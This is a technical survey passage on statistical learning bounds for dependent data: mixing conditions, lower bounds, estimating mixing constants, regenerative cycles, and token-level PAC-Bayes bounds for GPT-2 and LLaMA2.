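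Functions with a limited slope satisfy the condition because a tall spike must be wide. Suppose that $X$ is uniform on an interval of length 1 and $g$ has slope at most 1 and values between $-1$ and 1. A peak of height $h$ makes the mean square of $g$ at least $h^3/3$, so $h\le1.44\,\|g\|_{L^2}^{2/3}$ and the condition holds with $\eta=2/3$. Finite classes and linear regression with sub-Gaussian inputs also satisfy it. Threshold classifiers don't, because two classifiers with nearby thresholds differ by 1 on the tiny interval between those thresholds.

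In its informal version, the theorem bounds the mean squared distance between the trained predictor and $f_\star$, up to a constant factor, by

$$r_\star^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2\log(1/\delta)}n+\text{terms of higher order},\qquad\sigma_w^2=\sup_g\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{t=1}^n\frac{W_tg(X_t)}{\|g\|_{L^2}}\Big).$$

The radius $r_\star$ depends on $\sigma_w$ and the complexity of the class near $f_\star$. If the class has $d$ parameters, the sum of the first two terms is of order $\sigma_w^2(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$. The mixing coefficients affect only the higher-order terms.

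The data must be stationary and β-mixing, and the class must be either convex or realisable. The condition on the class matters even for independent data, because a non-convex class can contain two very different predictors that are almost equally good, and least squares can then be slow to find the better one. An estimator that can also mix two predictors does not need this condition.

For the autoregressive process, the leading term agrees with both direct calculations. In the class of constants, $W_t=x_t-\mu$ and $\sigma_w^2$ tends to 100. In the linear class, $W_t=\eta_t$ and $\sigma_w^2=1$. Most real problems lie somewhere between these two. Suppose that $Y_t=wX_t+u_t$, where both the input $X_t$ and the noise $u_t$ are autoregressive, with mean zero and coefficients 0.9 and $\rho$, and are independent of each other. The products $u_tX_t$ then have correlation $(0.9\rho)^k$, and dependence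 multiplies the excess risk by

$$\frac{1+0.9\rho}{1-0.9\rho}.$$

This is 1 for $\rho=0$, 2.6 for $\rho=0.5$ and 9.5 for $\rho=0.9$. The class contains the conditional mean given the inputs in all three cases, so realisability in that sense is not enough to prevent dependence from reducing the effective number of examples. The noise must also be unpredictable from its own past.

### A bound with an additive mixing time

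All these results concern the squared error. Andreas Maurer's *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* takes a different route, for any non-negative loss that changes gradually with the observation. If most new observations fall close to old ones, a predictor with a small loss at every training point must do well on new data. For losses up to 1 that change by at most $L$ per unit of distance $\mathrm{dist}$, the bound is

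$$R_{\text{marg}}(h)\le\max_{i\le n-\tau}\ell(h,Z_i)+\frac{2L}{n-\tau}\sum_{t=\tau+1}^n\min_{i\le t-\tau}\mathrm{dist}(Z_t,Z_i)+\varphi(\tau)+\frac{e\,D\log(1/\delta)}{n-\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a time gap of the analyst's choice and $LD$ limits how far any loss can vary. The second term measures how far each observation lies from those at least $\tau$ steps before it, which the learner can compute. No mixing coefficient or gap multiplies the other terms, so $\tau$ enters only by shortening the sequence.

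Even if the theorem were correct, it would be limited in three ways. The bound contains the *largest* training loss instead of the average, so it suits models that fit nearly every example. The distances shrink quickly only if the data are essentially low-dimensional. The process must also be φ-mixing, which rules out the Gaussian autoregressive process.

As printed, however, the theorem is false. A counterexample is a chain with a common state and a rare one, at distance 1 from each other, and a predictor whose loss is 0 in the common state and 1 in the rare one. The chain enters the rare state with probability 0.00001 and leaves it with probability 0.01, so it spends about 0.1% of its time there and the predictor's risk is 0.001. A stationary sequence of 100,000 steps misses the rare state with probability 0.37. All training losses and distances are then zero, and for $\tau=1{,}000$ and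 $\delta=0.05$ the bound is 0.00013. Under the theorem, the bound should fail on at most 5% of sequences, but it fails on 37%.

The proof requires the probability that observation $t$ is far from the old ones given the past up to step $t-\tau$, but its martingale lemma gives the probability conditional on the past up to step $t-1$. Here the first probability is about 0.001 and the second is about 0.00001, because a chain that was in the common state one step ago is almost certainly still there. Applying the lemma separately to $\tau$ interleaved subsequences repairs the proof, but the last term becomes $e\tau D\log(\tau/\delta)/(n-\tau)$. The gap $\tau$ therefore does multiply that term, though not the others.

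### Lower bounds

Upper bounds cannot show whether a cost is real, since a better proof might remove it. Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, determined what any algorithm must pay on Markov chains. In their setting, the best linear predictor for $d$-dimensional inputs has noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the learner knows only that the mixing time is at most some $\tau$. Without realisability, every algorithm has an expected excess risk of order at least

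$$\frac{\tau\sigma^2d}n$$

on some such chain, once $n$ is large enough. For independent data it would be $\sigma^2d/n$.

The construction is easiest to see with one input, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and a target that is always 1. The class contains the predictors $wx$. The best coefficient $w$ is the share of time the chain spends at $+1$ minus the share it spends at $-1$, so learning $w$ means estimating a mean. Suppose the chain leaves $-1$ with probability 0.05 and leaves $+1$ with probability either 0.05 or 0.053. In 10,000 steps it leaves $+1$ about 250 times, which is too few to tell the two cases apart reliably, even though the best coefficient differs by 0.03 between them. Ten thousand independent inputs would be enough to estimate the coefficient to within about 0.01. Adding a constant to the class would make the problem trivial, so the difficulty arises entirely because the class does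 not contain the target.

A crude method attains the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It runs stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each example, on only one observation per mixing time (times a logarithmic factor). Running the same algorithm on all the data with a constant step size can converge to the wrong coefficients, because each residual is correlated with the next input.

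Discarding data is a poor strategy when the noise is independent. Bresler and colleagues prove that in this case the noise adds only $\sigma^2d/n$ to the excess risk, with no mixing-time factor. Stochastic gradient descent on the full sequence can still incur that factor, but running many copies in parallel on interleaved observations and averaging them avoids it. In the second autoregressive task, keeping one pair of neighbouring values in every 100 would raise the excess risk from 0.0001 to 0.01.

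Another theorem in the same paper shows that the waiting period is unavoidable, with or without noise. The proof uses a chain with a rare state, like the one that refutes the additive bound. A learner cannot learn the coefficient for an input until that input occurs. If the rare state has probability $1/\kappa$, it takes on the order of $\kappa\tau$ steps to appear, compared with $\kappa$ for independent draws. On the chain above, that is about 100,000 steps instead of 1,000.

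#### The worst chain and the given chain

The factor of $\tau$ describes the worst chain with a given mixing time. *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reconciles this factor with its own results, which concern one fixed process. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance of a block sum, divided by the block length $k$, is at most $k$ times the variance of one term. Equality holds if the data are constant within each block. A bound for every process with a given mixing time must allow for this case, whereas a bound for one process can use that process's actual variance.

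*Optimal and instance-dependent guarantees for Markovian linear stochastic approximation* (2021) gives a lower bound of this second kind for algorithms that solve linear equations from noisy Markov data. Even a learner who knows the problem to within a small neighbourhood cannot beat a limit set by the covariance of the Markov noise in that problem. The variance of sums is therefore the right measure of how much dependence reduces the effective number of examples.

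Two papers from 2026 confirm the worst-case factor for other problems. *High-Probability PL-SGD with Markovian Noise* uses the two-state chain, with states $-1$ and $+1$, as the noise in minimising $x^2/2$. With step sizes $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$, stochastic gradient descent averages the noise, so the task is again mean estimation. The paper proves that no guarantee covering all problems of its type can shrink faster than the mixing time divided by the number of steps. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* studies temporal-difference learning, which estimates the long-run value of each state from a single sequence. Its upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors over all problems with mixing time below a given limit.

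### A factor, a waiting period or nothing

For a stationary process and a class with one parameter, the cost in the leading term is the factor

$$F=1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\mathrm{corr}(V_t,V_{t+k}),\qquad V_t=W_t\,g(X_t),$$

so $n$ steps are worth $n/F$ independent examples. If the residuals are martingale differences, all the correlations vanish and $F=1$. Dependence then costs only a waiting period, provided that no predictor in the class hides its errors in rare inputs. Otherwise, $F$ depends on how long the products $V_t$ stay correlated. It can be of the order of the mixing time, and a guarantee for every problem with that mixing time has to assume that it is.

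Dependence helps when the correlations are negative. If the autoregressive coefficient is $-0.9$, high values follow low ones and their errors cancel. The sample average is then as accurate as one from $19n$ independent draws, although the process mixes as fast as it does with $+0.9$.

| Task, for 10,000 steps | $F$ | Equivalent independent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the process, coefficient 0.9 | 19 | 526 |
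| Slope, input and noise both with coefficient 0.9 | 9.5 | 1,050 |
| Slope, input with coefficient 0.9, noise with 0.5 | 2.6 | 3,800 |
| Next value from the last, any coefficient between $-1$ and 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Mean of the process, coefficient $-0.9$ | 0.053 | 190,000 |

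## What must be known about the data-generating process?

For independent examples, a learner can compute the whole bound from the data and the chosen prior weights and failure probability. Bounds on the marginal risk for dependent data also contain a mixing coefficient, a mixing time or an eigenvalue, which are properties of an unknown process. (Martingale bounds need no such constant, but they control the conditional risk on seen contexts.)

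The usual solution is to assume a value for the constant, but Karagulyan and Alquier (2026) explain in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* how this can go wrong. For example, an analyst might assume that the spectral gap, which is larger for chains that mix faster, is at least 0.1. The guarantee is void if the true gap is 0.05. If the gap is 0.9, the guarantee holds, but the margin is three times as wide as necessary.

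### What the data cannot rule out

No formula based on the data alone can replace the assumption for every stationary ergodic process. Take the two coins again, which land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.2, and suppose that before each flip somebody swaps them with probability one in a million. The process is now ergodic, and the marginal risk of "always heads" is 0.5. But 99% of sequences of 10,000 flips contain no swap. Half of those consist of independent flips of the first coin, so "always heads" has a training error near 0.2.

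Suppose a learner can compute from the data an upper limit on the marginal risk that holds with 95% confidence for every stationary ergodic process. On the swapping process, this limit can be below 0.5 for at most 5% of sequences. About 49.5% of the sequences contain only flips of the first coin, so the limit can be below 0.5 for at most about a tenth of those. Because the limit depends only on the data, it is also vacuous about nine times out of ten when the coins are never swapped, so that the data are i.i.d. and the true risk is 0.2. Longer sequences do not help, because the argument works for any length if swaps are rare enough.

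### Convergence without a rate

Ergodicity alone guarantees that training error eventually becomes accurate for simple classes. Adams and Nobel (2010), in *Uniform convergence of Vapnik-Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling*, prove that for any countable class with a finite VC dimension, the largest difference between training error and marginal risk tends to zero under every stationary ergodic process. This covers threshold classifiers, since restricting the thresholds to rational numbers makes the class countable without changing the largest difference. The theorem does not apply to the worst-case sequence on which thresholds fail, because that sequence is not stationary.

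Ergodicity is itself a weak form of mixing. An equivalent definition is that for any events $A$ and $B$ that each concern finitely many consecutive observations,

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}P(A\text{ now and }B\text{ after }k\text{ steps})\to P(A)\,P(B).$$

Ergodicity requires past and future to become independent on average, but not at any particular rate. Sample averages can therefore converge arbitrarily slowly, and Adams and Nobel note that probability bounds like those for i.i.d. data are impossible.

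Their proof cannot use symmetrisation or independent blocks, so it starts by supposing that the frequencies do not converge uniformly. Then for every $L$ the class contains $L$ sets that overlap in all $2^L$ possible ways, which means its VC dimension is infinite. The argument assumes nothing about the process except that the frequency of each single set converges.

The class must be countable, or closely approximated by a countable one. Suppose a point starts at a random position on a circle and moves by the same irrational fraction of a turn at every step. For each point on the circle, let the class contain the set of all positions reachable from it by moving forwards or backwards in these steps. Two such sets are either identical or disjoint, so the VC dimension is 1. Each set is countable and has probability zero, yet one of them contains every observation, so the largest gap stays at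 1 however many observations there are. If the points were independent and uniform, no two would fall in the same set, and the largest gap would be $1/n$.

A class with a finite VC dimension may not contain a good predictor. To approach the best possible predictor, a learner has to use larger classes as the data accumulate, and how quickly the classes can safely grow depends on the unknown rate of convergence. Andrew Nobel proved in 1999 that for every regression or classification procedure, there is a stationary ergodic process on which it does not converge to the best predictor.

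Steve Hanneke's *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2021) identifies which processes allow learning when the labels are a fixed, noise-free function of the inputs. A learner can drive its long-run error to zero for every such function exactly when, for any sequence of sets that shrinks to the empty set, the long-run share of time that the inputs spend in those sets tends to zero. Every stationary process meets this condition. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on do not, because they eventually stay above any number, and the label at one input gives no information about the label at the next.

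For each process that satisfies Hanneke's condition, some learning method works, but the method may depend on the process. No single method works for all these processes when the inputs can be any real numbers and the learner must fix its predictor after training, but one does if the learner can keep adjusting to new inputs without seeing their labels. These results describe what happens as the sample size grows to infinity and give no error bound for a particular sample size.

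### Estimating mixing coefficients from one sequence

Another approach is to estimate the unknown constants, as McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish did for β-mixing with histograms. They divided the range of the observations into bins and compared the joint frequencies of past and future bins with those expected if past and future were independent. Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021), in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, report that they could not verify some of the main claims of this work, which implicitly assumes that the observations have smooth densities.

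Their own method needs only stationarity and ergodicity. It also divides the range into small cells and replaces probabilities with observed frequencies, but it uses finer cells and longer stretches of the sequence as the data grow. Its estimates of the sums $\alpha(1)+\alpha(2)+\dots$ and $\beta(1)+\beta(2)+\dots$ converge to the true values, or to infinity if the sums are infinite. If a sum is finite, its individual coefficients can be estimated too.

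Khaleghi and Lugosi left the φ-mixing case open because the definition conditions on events that may be arbitrarily rare, and frequencies based on few cases are unreliable. Yao (2026) solved the problem in *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients*. The estimator ignores conditioning events whose observed frequency is below a cutoff that shrinks to zero as the data grow. The method is far from practical, since three consecutive observations, each recorded to three binary digits, already give 512 cells and $2^{512}$ events.

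Karagulyan and Alquier point out that Khaleghi and Lugosi's estimates come without confidence intervals, so the estimates cannot be used to make a bound empirical. No useful upper confidence limit exists in this generality, because data can reveal dependence but cannot rule it out at time scales longer than the sequence. In the swapping-coins example, the β coefficients add up to about 250,000, while for independent flips of one coin they add up to zero, yet 10,000 flips are usually too few to distinguish the two cases.

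Even for processes that mix quickly, $\beta$ is hard to estimate precisely enough. With 50 blocks of 100 steps on the two-state chain, the block bound requires $\beta(100)$ to be below about 0.0005. Estimating $\beta(100)$ from 10,000 steps by counting how often states 100 steps apart agree gives a typical error of about 0.015, thirty times that limit.

### Using the Markov property

Markov chains avoid this problem because the behaviour over one step determines the behaviour over a hundred. Suppose a learner knows that the data come from a two-state chain with the same probability $p$ of a change in either state, but does not know $p$. The changes are independent events, so 500 changes in 10,000 steps show with 97.5% confidence that $p$ is at least about 0.0457. The spectral bound from the first view then gives an effective sample size of at least

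$$n\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}=\frac{np}{1-p}\approx479,$$

compared with 526 if $p$ is known to be 0.05. Giving each of the two steps half of the allowed failure probability, we get a margin of 0.105 for 1,000 predictors, instead of 0.097. Once the learner can assume the structure of the process, estimating the constant costs little.

Karagulyan and Alquier extend this idea to other Markov chains. In their setting the inputs form a stationary chain, and each label depends only on the current input. The constant they use is the pseudo-spectral gap, which Paulin introduced for chains that may look different when run backwards. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities and $P^*$ the matrix for the reversed chain. The product $(P^*)^kP^k$ always describes a reversible chain, so it has an ordinary spectral gap $\gamma$, equal to 1 minus its second-largest eigenvalue. The pseudo-spectral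 gap is the best value per step:

$$\gamma_{\text{ps}}=\max_{k\ge1}\frac{\gamma\big((P^*)^kP^k\big)}{k}.$$

The pseudo-spectral gap is 1 for independent draws and approaches 0 as mixing slows. The two-state chain is its own reversal, so $k=1$ gives $1-0.9^2=0.19$ and $k=2$ gives $(1-0.9^4)/2\approx0.17$. The gap is the largest such value over all $k$, which is 0.19.

For losses between 0 and 1 and any fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and $n/10$, their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every posterior $\rho$,

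$$E_\rho[R_{\text{marg}}(h)]\le E_\rho[\hat R(h)]+\frac{2\lambda\big(1+\frac1{n\gamma_{\text{ps}}}\big)}{n-10\lambda}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\log\frac1\delta}{\lambda\gamma_{\text{ps}}}.$$

The proof follows the PAC-Bayes proof for martingales, with a Bernstein-type inequality of Paulin's in place of the martingale step. For $N$ equally weighted predictors, the margin becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{8(1+\varepsilon)\log(N/\delta)}{n\gamma_{\text{ps}}}\Big(1+\frac1{n\gamma_{\text{ps}}}\Big)},$$

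provided that $n$ exceeds roughly $50(1+\varepsilon)\log(N/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2\gamma_{\text{ps}})$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a number that the analyst chooses.

For the two-state chain with 1,000 predictors, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.7$, the condition requires about 9,040 steps, so 10,000 are just enough. The margin is 0.27.

Karagulyan and Alquier describe $n\gamma_{\text{ps}}$ as an effective sample size. Here it is 1,900, but the bound's margin is 0.27, whereas 1,900 independent examples would give 0.05. A margin of 0.27 corresponds to only about 70 independent examples, because the bound has $8(1+\varepsilon)$ where Hoeffding's inequality has $1/2$. The margin is easily reduced, since the proof bounds the variance of the loss by 1, but a loss between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most $1/4$. Using $1/4$ and the best $\lambda$ gives a margin of 0.15.

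#### From a known gap to an estimated one

If the chain has finitely many states, the learner can estimate $\gamma_{\text{ps}}$ by a method due to Wolfer and Kontorovich. The learner counts transitions to estimate $P$, divides the spectral gap of $(\hat P^*)^k\hat P^k$ by $k$ for each $k=1,\dots,K$, and takes the largest result. If this estimate is within a relative error $\varepsilon$ of the truth, it can replace $\gamma_{\text{ps}}$ in the bound with a slightly wider margin. On the two-state chain with $\varepsilon=0.7$, an estimate of exactly 0.19 would give a margin of 0.35 instead of 0.27.

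The learner can compute this margin from the data, but not its confidence level. The upper bound on the probability of a bad estimate falls exponentially with $n$, at a rate that depends on the true gap and on the probability of the chain's rarest state, both of which are unknown. If a rare state that the chain leaves slowly is missing from the data, the chain appears to mix faster than it does.

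Infinitely many states make the problem worse, because some states must have arbitrarily small probabilities. Strong assumptions about the chain can help. For example, if we assume the chain is an autoregressive process with coefficient $a$ and noise variance 1, the gap is $1-a^2$, the reciprocal of the variance of each observation. We can therefore estimate the gap from the average of the squared observations. The gap is positive even though the process is not φ-mixing.

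With $a=0.9$ and 10,000 steps, the estimate has a typical relative error of about 4%, but the proven confidence interval allows a relative error of 1,300%. Reducing the guaranteed error to 50% takes about seven million steps.

#### What the simulations found

Karagulyan and Alquier tested the empirical bound on chains with 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 states, using sequences of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. The task was to predict a binary label with a threshold on the state. They varied the mixing speed by combining independent sampling with a very slow chain in different proportions. The slow chain has two sticky states, which it leaves with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 per step.

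The estimator was poor for very short sequences but good for long ones, and it was more accurate when the gap was large. Small gaps were also harder to estimate in a check with 100 repetitions, 100 states and 1,000 steps. The bounds with the true and the estimated gap differed noticeably only for short sequences, where both were vacuous. The margin is about 0.69 for 100 steps, 0.22 for 1,000 and 0.07 for 10,000, with 20 predictors, $\delta=0.05$ and the largest possible gap of 1. When the gap was close to zero, the bound became unreliable even for long sequences. Karagulyan and Alquier conclude that some mild assumption, such as a gap of at least $n^{-a}$ for a chosen $a$, is unavoidable in practice.

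The simulations' settings violate the theorem's condition on the sample size, so its guarantee does not cover them. They use $\varepsilon=0.1/n^{1/3}$, which is about 0.005 for 10,000 steps. With 20 predictors and $\delta=0.05$, an $\varepsilon$ this small requires about 14 million steps even if the gap is 1. A larger $\varepsilon$ satisfies the condition but widens the margin. The two curves agree closely, which shows that the estimator works well on these chains but does not establish the confidence level.

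### Cycles instead of mixing constants

Some processes visibly start afresh at regeneration times, a property that Banerjee and Alquier (2026) use in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*. After each regeneration time, the future is independent of the past and follows the same law as after any other. In a chain with finitely or countably many states, each visit to a chosen state is a regeneration time. The observations between consecutive visits form a cycle, and the cycles are i.i.d. even though the observations within them are dependent.

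The process need not be a Markov chain. Banerjee and Alquier give the example of a queue in which one customer arrives in each time slot with probability $p<1/2$, and otherwise none does. Each customer takes two slots to serve. The length of the queue is not a Markov chain, because it does not show whether the current customer is halfway through service. But the queue starts afresh whenever it is empty, which happens on average every $(1-p)/(1-2p)$ slots.

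The learner must be able to see the regeneration times. A chain on the real numbers may never return to exactly the same state. Nummelin splitting can create artificial regeneration times for such chains, but it requires a set of states and a lower limit on the transition probabilities from that set, which are usually unknown.

Let $\Delta_j$ be the length of cycle $j$ and $L_j$ the total loss of a predictor during it. The long-run risk $R$, which equals the marginal risk for a stationary process, is the expected loss per cycle divided by the expected length. Hence

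$$\xi_j=\Delta_jR-L_j$$

has mean zero. Each loss is between 0 and 1, so $|\xi_j|\le\Delta_j$. The $\xi_j$ are independent, and the learner can observe the limit on each one. The i.i.d. proof therefore applies with observed cycle lengths in place of mixing constants.

Two complications remain. Cycles can be arbitrarily long, so the proof sets aside those longer than a limit $u$, chosen in advance. The number of cycles in $n$ steps is also random, so the proof uses a supermartingale and stops it at the first cycle that ends after step $n$. The result for a single predictor is that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

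$$\big|R-\hat R\big|\le\frac{3\sqrt{H\log(J/\delta)}+2u\big(\log(J/\delta)+1\big)+T}{D}+\frac{M\,b(u)}{D}.$$

The empirical risk $\hat R$ covers only completed cycles, and $D$ is their total length. $H$ is the sum of the squared lengths of completed cycles up to length $u$, $T$ is the total length of the longer ones, and $M$ is the number of completed cycles plus one. $J$ comes from a union bound and grows only logarithmically with $n/u$.

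Everything on the right comes from the data or the analyst's choices except

$$b(u)=E\big[\Delta\,\mathbf 1\{\Delta>u\}\big],$$

the contribution of long cycles to the mean cycle length.

On the two-state chain, we can start a new cycle at every visit to state 0. With 10,000 steps, 1,000 predictors and $\delta=0.05$, the bound gives a margin of about 0.74, which is vacuous. A PAC-Bayes version with a tuning parameter fixed in advance avoids the factor of 3. With $u=120$ and a well-chosen parameter, it gives a margin of about 0.28, close to that from Karagulyan and Alquier's theorem when the gap is known. The unobservable term contributes only 0.008 of the 0.28.

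The learner cannot verify from the data that this contribution is small. Suppose each cycle also had a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a million steps. The process would spend a third of its time in such cycles, but 99.5% of sequences of 10,000 steps starting in state 0 would never enter one. The term $b(u)$ would rise by about 1, adding 0.5 to the margin. This is the same problem as with the swapping coins, but here it affects only one term.

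An assumption about the tail of the cycle lengths gives a bound on $b(u)$. If the probability of a cycle longer than $t$ falls exponentially and $u$ grows like $\log n$ with a suitable constant, $b(u)$ is of order $(\log n)/n$, well below the main term of order $1/\sqrt n$. If the probability falls like $t^{-\alpha}$, $b(u)$ is still of smaller order than the main term for $\alpha>2$. For $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the whole bound shrinks only like $n^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, and the unobservable term $b(u)$ can be as large as the rest.

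The term $b(u)$ is the same for every predictor, so a learner can choose a predictor without knowing it, by minimising the rest of the PAC-Bayes bound. Banerjee and Alquier prove that if the cycle lengths have an exponential tail and the prior gives enough weight to good predictors, the resulting posterior has an expected excess risk over the best predictor in the class of order $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$, the same as for i.i.d. data. The learner needs to know the speed of the exponential decay and its constant only to compute a numerical guarantee on the chosen predictor's risk.

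#### How good the cycle bound is

Let $m$ be the mean cycle length, and suppose that the cycle length has a moment of order slightly above two that is at most a constant $C$ times the corresponding power of $m$. Banerjee and Alquier show that the smallest error any method can guarantee for all such processes from $n$ steps, at a fixed confidence level, is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. The lower bound uses a process in which each cycle consists of $m$ copies of one coin toss. The $n$ steps then contain only about $n/m$ tosses, and knowing $m$ does not help.

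The lower and upper bounds both scale as $\sqrt{m/n}$, which determines the order of the error, but their constants are too far apart to determine its size. For $\delta=0.05$ and $C=1$, the lower bound is $0.044\sqrt{m/n}$ and the upper bound is about $1{,}100\sqrt{m/n}$.

The mean cycle length can also understate the effect of dependence. On the two-state chain it is only 2, but estimating the share of time in state 1 from $n$ steps is as hard as estimating it from $n/19$ independent tosses, because cycle lengths vary widely. On this chain, 95% of cycles last one step and the rest average 21. The constant $C$ must be large to allow for this variation.

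The cycles do reveal the factor of 19. Banerjee and Alquier estimate the variance of the average loss by

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1D\sum_j\big(L_j-\Delta_j\hat R\big)^2,$$

with the sum over completed cycles, and prove that $\sqrt D\,(R-\hat R)/\hat\sigma$ approaches a standard normal distribution. For the predictor "always 0" on the two-state chain, $\hat\sigma^2$ is close to $19/4$, which gives a 95% interval of about $\pm0.043$ around the training error. The learner needs no mixing constant, gap or tail assumption to compute it. But the 95% holds only in the limit of long sequences, and without an assumption about long cycles the data cannot show whether 10,000 steps are enough.

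## What the bounds show for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. We can treat its training documents as independent draws, but the tokens within a document depend heavily on one another. The sample size in an i.i.d. bound is therefore the number of documents, whereas in a martingale bound it is the number of tokens. The public dataset Amber, for example, has 1.2 trillion tokens. If its documents average 1,000 tokens, there are 1.2 billion of them, and the i.i.d. bound's margin is about 32 times as wide as the martingale bound's.

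This difference matters because, as Finzi and colleagues note, modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The first non-vacuous bounds for language models, from an earlier paper by Lotfi and others, used the number of documents as the sample size. They required compressing a small model more than a hundredfold, and the compressed model produced ungrammatical text.

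### From compressed size to a bound

Lotfi and colleagues apply the Azuma–Hoeffding bound to individual tokens instead. They treat the dataset as one long sequence of independently drawn documents, each ending with a marker. The model's context does not extend back past the latest marker. The loss on a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is measured in bits. A model that gives all $V$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability has a loss of $\log_2V$, and a bound above this value is vacuous.

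As a prior, Lotfi and colleagues use description length, giving each model a weight of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the model. Nobody can compute $K$ in general, but any compressed file of the model gives an upper limit on it. For a file of $c$ bits,

$$\log\frac1{P(h)}\le c\log2+2\log c.$$

The last term accounts for stating the file's length, and is negligible for a file of billions of bits. One can shrink the file by quantising the model, that is, rounding its parameters so that each takes only a few bits. The bound then applies to the quantised model.

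The loss must also have a finite range, but $-\log_2p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix the model's prediction $p_\theta$ with a uniform guess:

$$p_h=(1-\alpha)\,p_\theta+\frac\alpha V.$$

With this mixing, every token has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, and the range of the loss is $\log_2(1+(1-\alpha)V/\alpha)$. For $V=32{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the range is 18.1 bits, and the mixing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits. A small extra component of the model can choose a different $\alpha$ for each context, which tightens the bound considerably. The ranges then depend on the data, and so does the best $\lambda$ in the proof. Proving the bound for a grid of values of $\lambda$ allows $\lambda$ to be chosen after seeing the data, and adds a negligible amount to the complexity term, which is already in the billions.

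### Bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA2

Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for two families of models that others had trained in the ordinary way, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA2. They used 9 billion tokens of web text for GPT-2 and the Amber dataset for LLaMA2, and stored each LLaMA2 parameter in 2 bits. The bound holds for every model in the class at once, so these need not be the texts on which the models were trained.

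| Model | Parameters | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing | Bound on the error rate of the top guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

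A loss of 4.28 bits corresponds to choosing among about 19 equally likely tokens, compared with 32,000 for random guessing.

In both families, the bound gets worse as the models get larger, and a rough calculation shows why. At 2 bits per parameter, LLaMA2-7B takes 14 billion bits, so its complexity term is about 9.7 billion. With $\alpha=0.1$, the margin is

$$18.1\sqrt{\frac{9.7\times10^9}{2\times1.2\times10^{12}}}\approx1.2\text{ bits}.$$

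The same formula gives 1.6 bits for the 13B model and 3.6 bits for the 70B model. Subtracting these margins from the bounds leaves about 3.1, 2.9 and 2.7 bits, from the smallest model to the largest, for the training loss and the loss added by smoothing. The largest model therefore predicts better than the smallest by about 0.4 bits, but its margin is 2.5 bits larger because of its size.

Counting tokens also changes which kind of compression works best. The document-level bounds required training a model through a small number of adjustable parameters, a method that gives a token-level bound of 10.49 bits for GPT-2 small. A less restrictive method, which builds each weight matrix from sparse blocks, gives 7.65 bits. Quantising the published model gives 7.61 bits, and the quantised model generates good text.

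### Markov chains as a baseline

Even a table of word frequencies beats random guessing, so Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for Markov chains that predict the next token from the last $k$ tokens, and for versions of GPT-2 small with context limited to $k$ tokens.

| Tokens of context | Bound for the Markov chain | Bound for GPT-2 small, quantised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
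| 2 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| 1,024 | – | 7.6 |

The Markov chains have slightly better bounds than GPT-2 when the context is empty or one token long. With longer contexts, the table of observed token combinations becomes so large that its description length makes the bound too loose to be useful. GPT-2 stores what it has learned about longer contexts much more compactly.

Lotfi and colleagues see this as evidence that transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, can capture long-range correlations. But most of the improvement comes from the first four tokens, and the other 1,020 lower the bound by only 0.3 bits. The bound for GPT-2 large, 10.47 bits, is non-vacuous, but a table of which token follows which has almost the same bound.

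In a further experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions, and others on random sequences of the same numbers. As they quantised the models more coarsely, accuracy fell far faster on the random sequences. A model can store a rule in few bits but must store random facts one by one, so a bound based on compressed size is lower for models that learn rules than for models that memorise.

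### Contexts outside the training text

The token-level bound covers only the conditional risk on contexts that appear in the training data, but almost every context longer than a few words in a new document is absent from that data. A vocabulary of 32,000 gives about $10^{18}$ possible four-token strings, nearly a million times the number of tokens in Amber.

Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that a model must still generalise to achieve low risk on seen contexts. Using LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true process, they resampled next tokens after contexts from Amber. The next-token distributions were often spread over many tokens, even late in a passage, so a model that had only memorised the training tokens would do badly on the resampled ones.

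They also compared this estimated risk with results on other tasks, using GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The correlation was 97.9% with average accuracy on other datasets and 99.1% with perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. This is weak evidence, because GPT-2 comes in only four sizes and any two quantities that improve steadily with size will be highly correlated. Lotfi and colleagues report similar correlations for the bounds themselves, but the bounds in the table above get worse with size even though the models improve.

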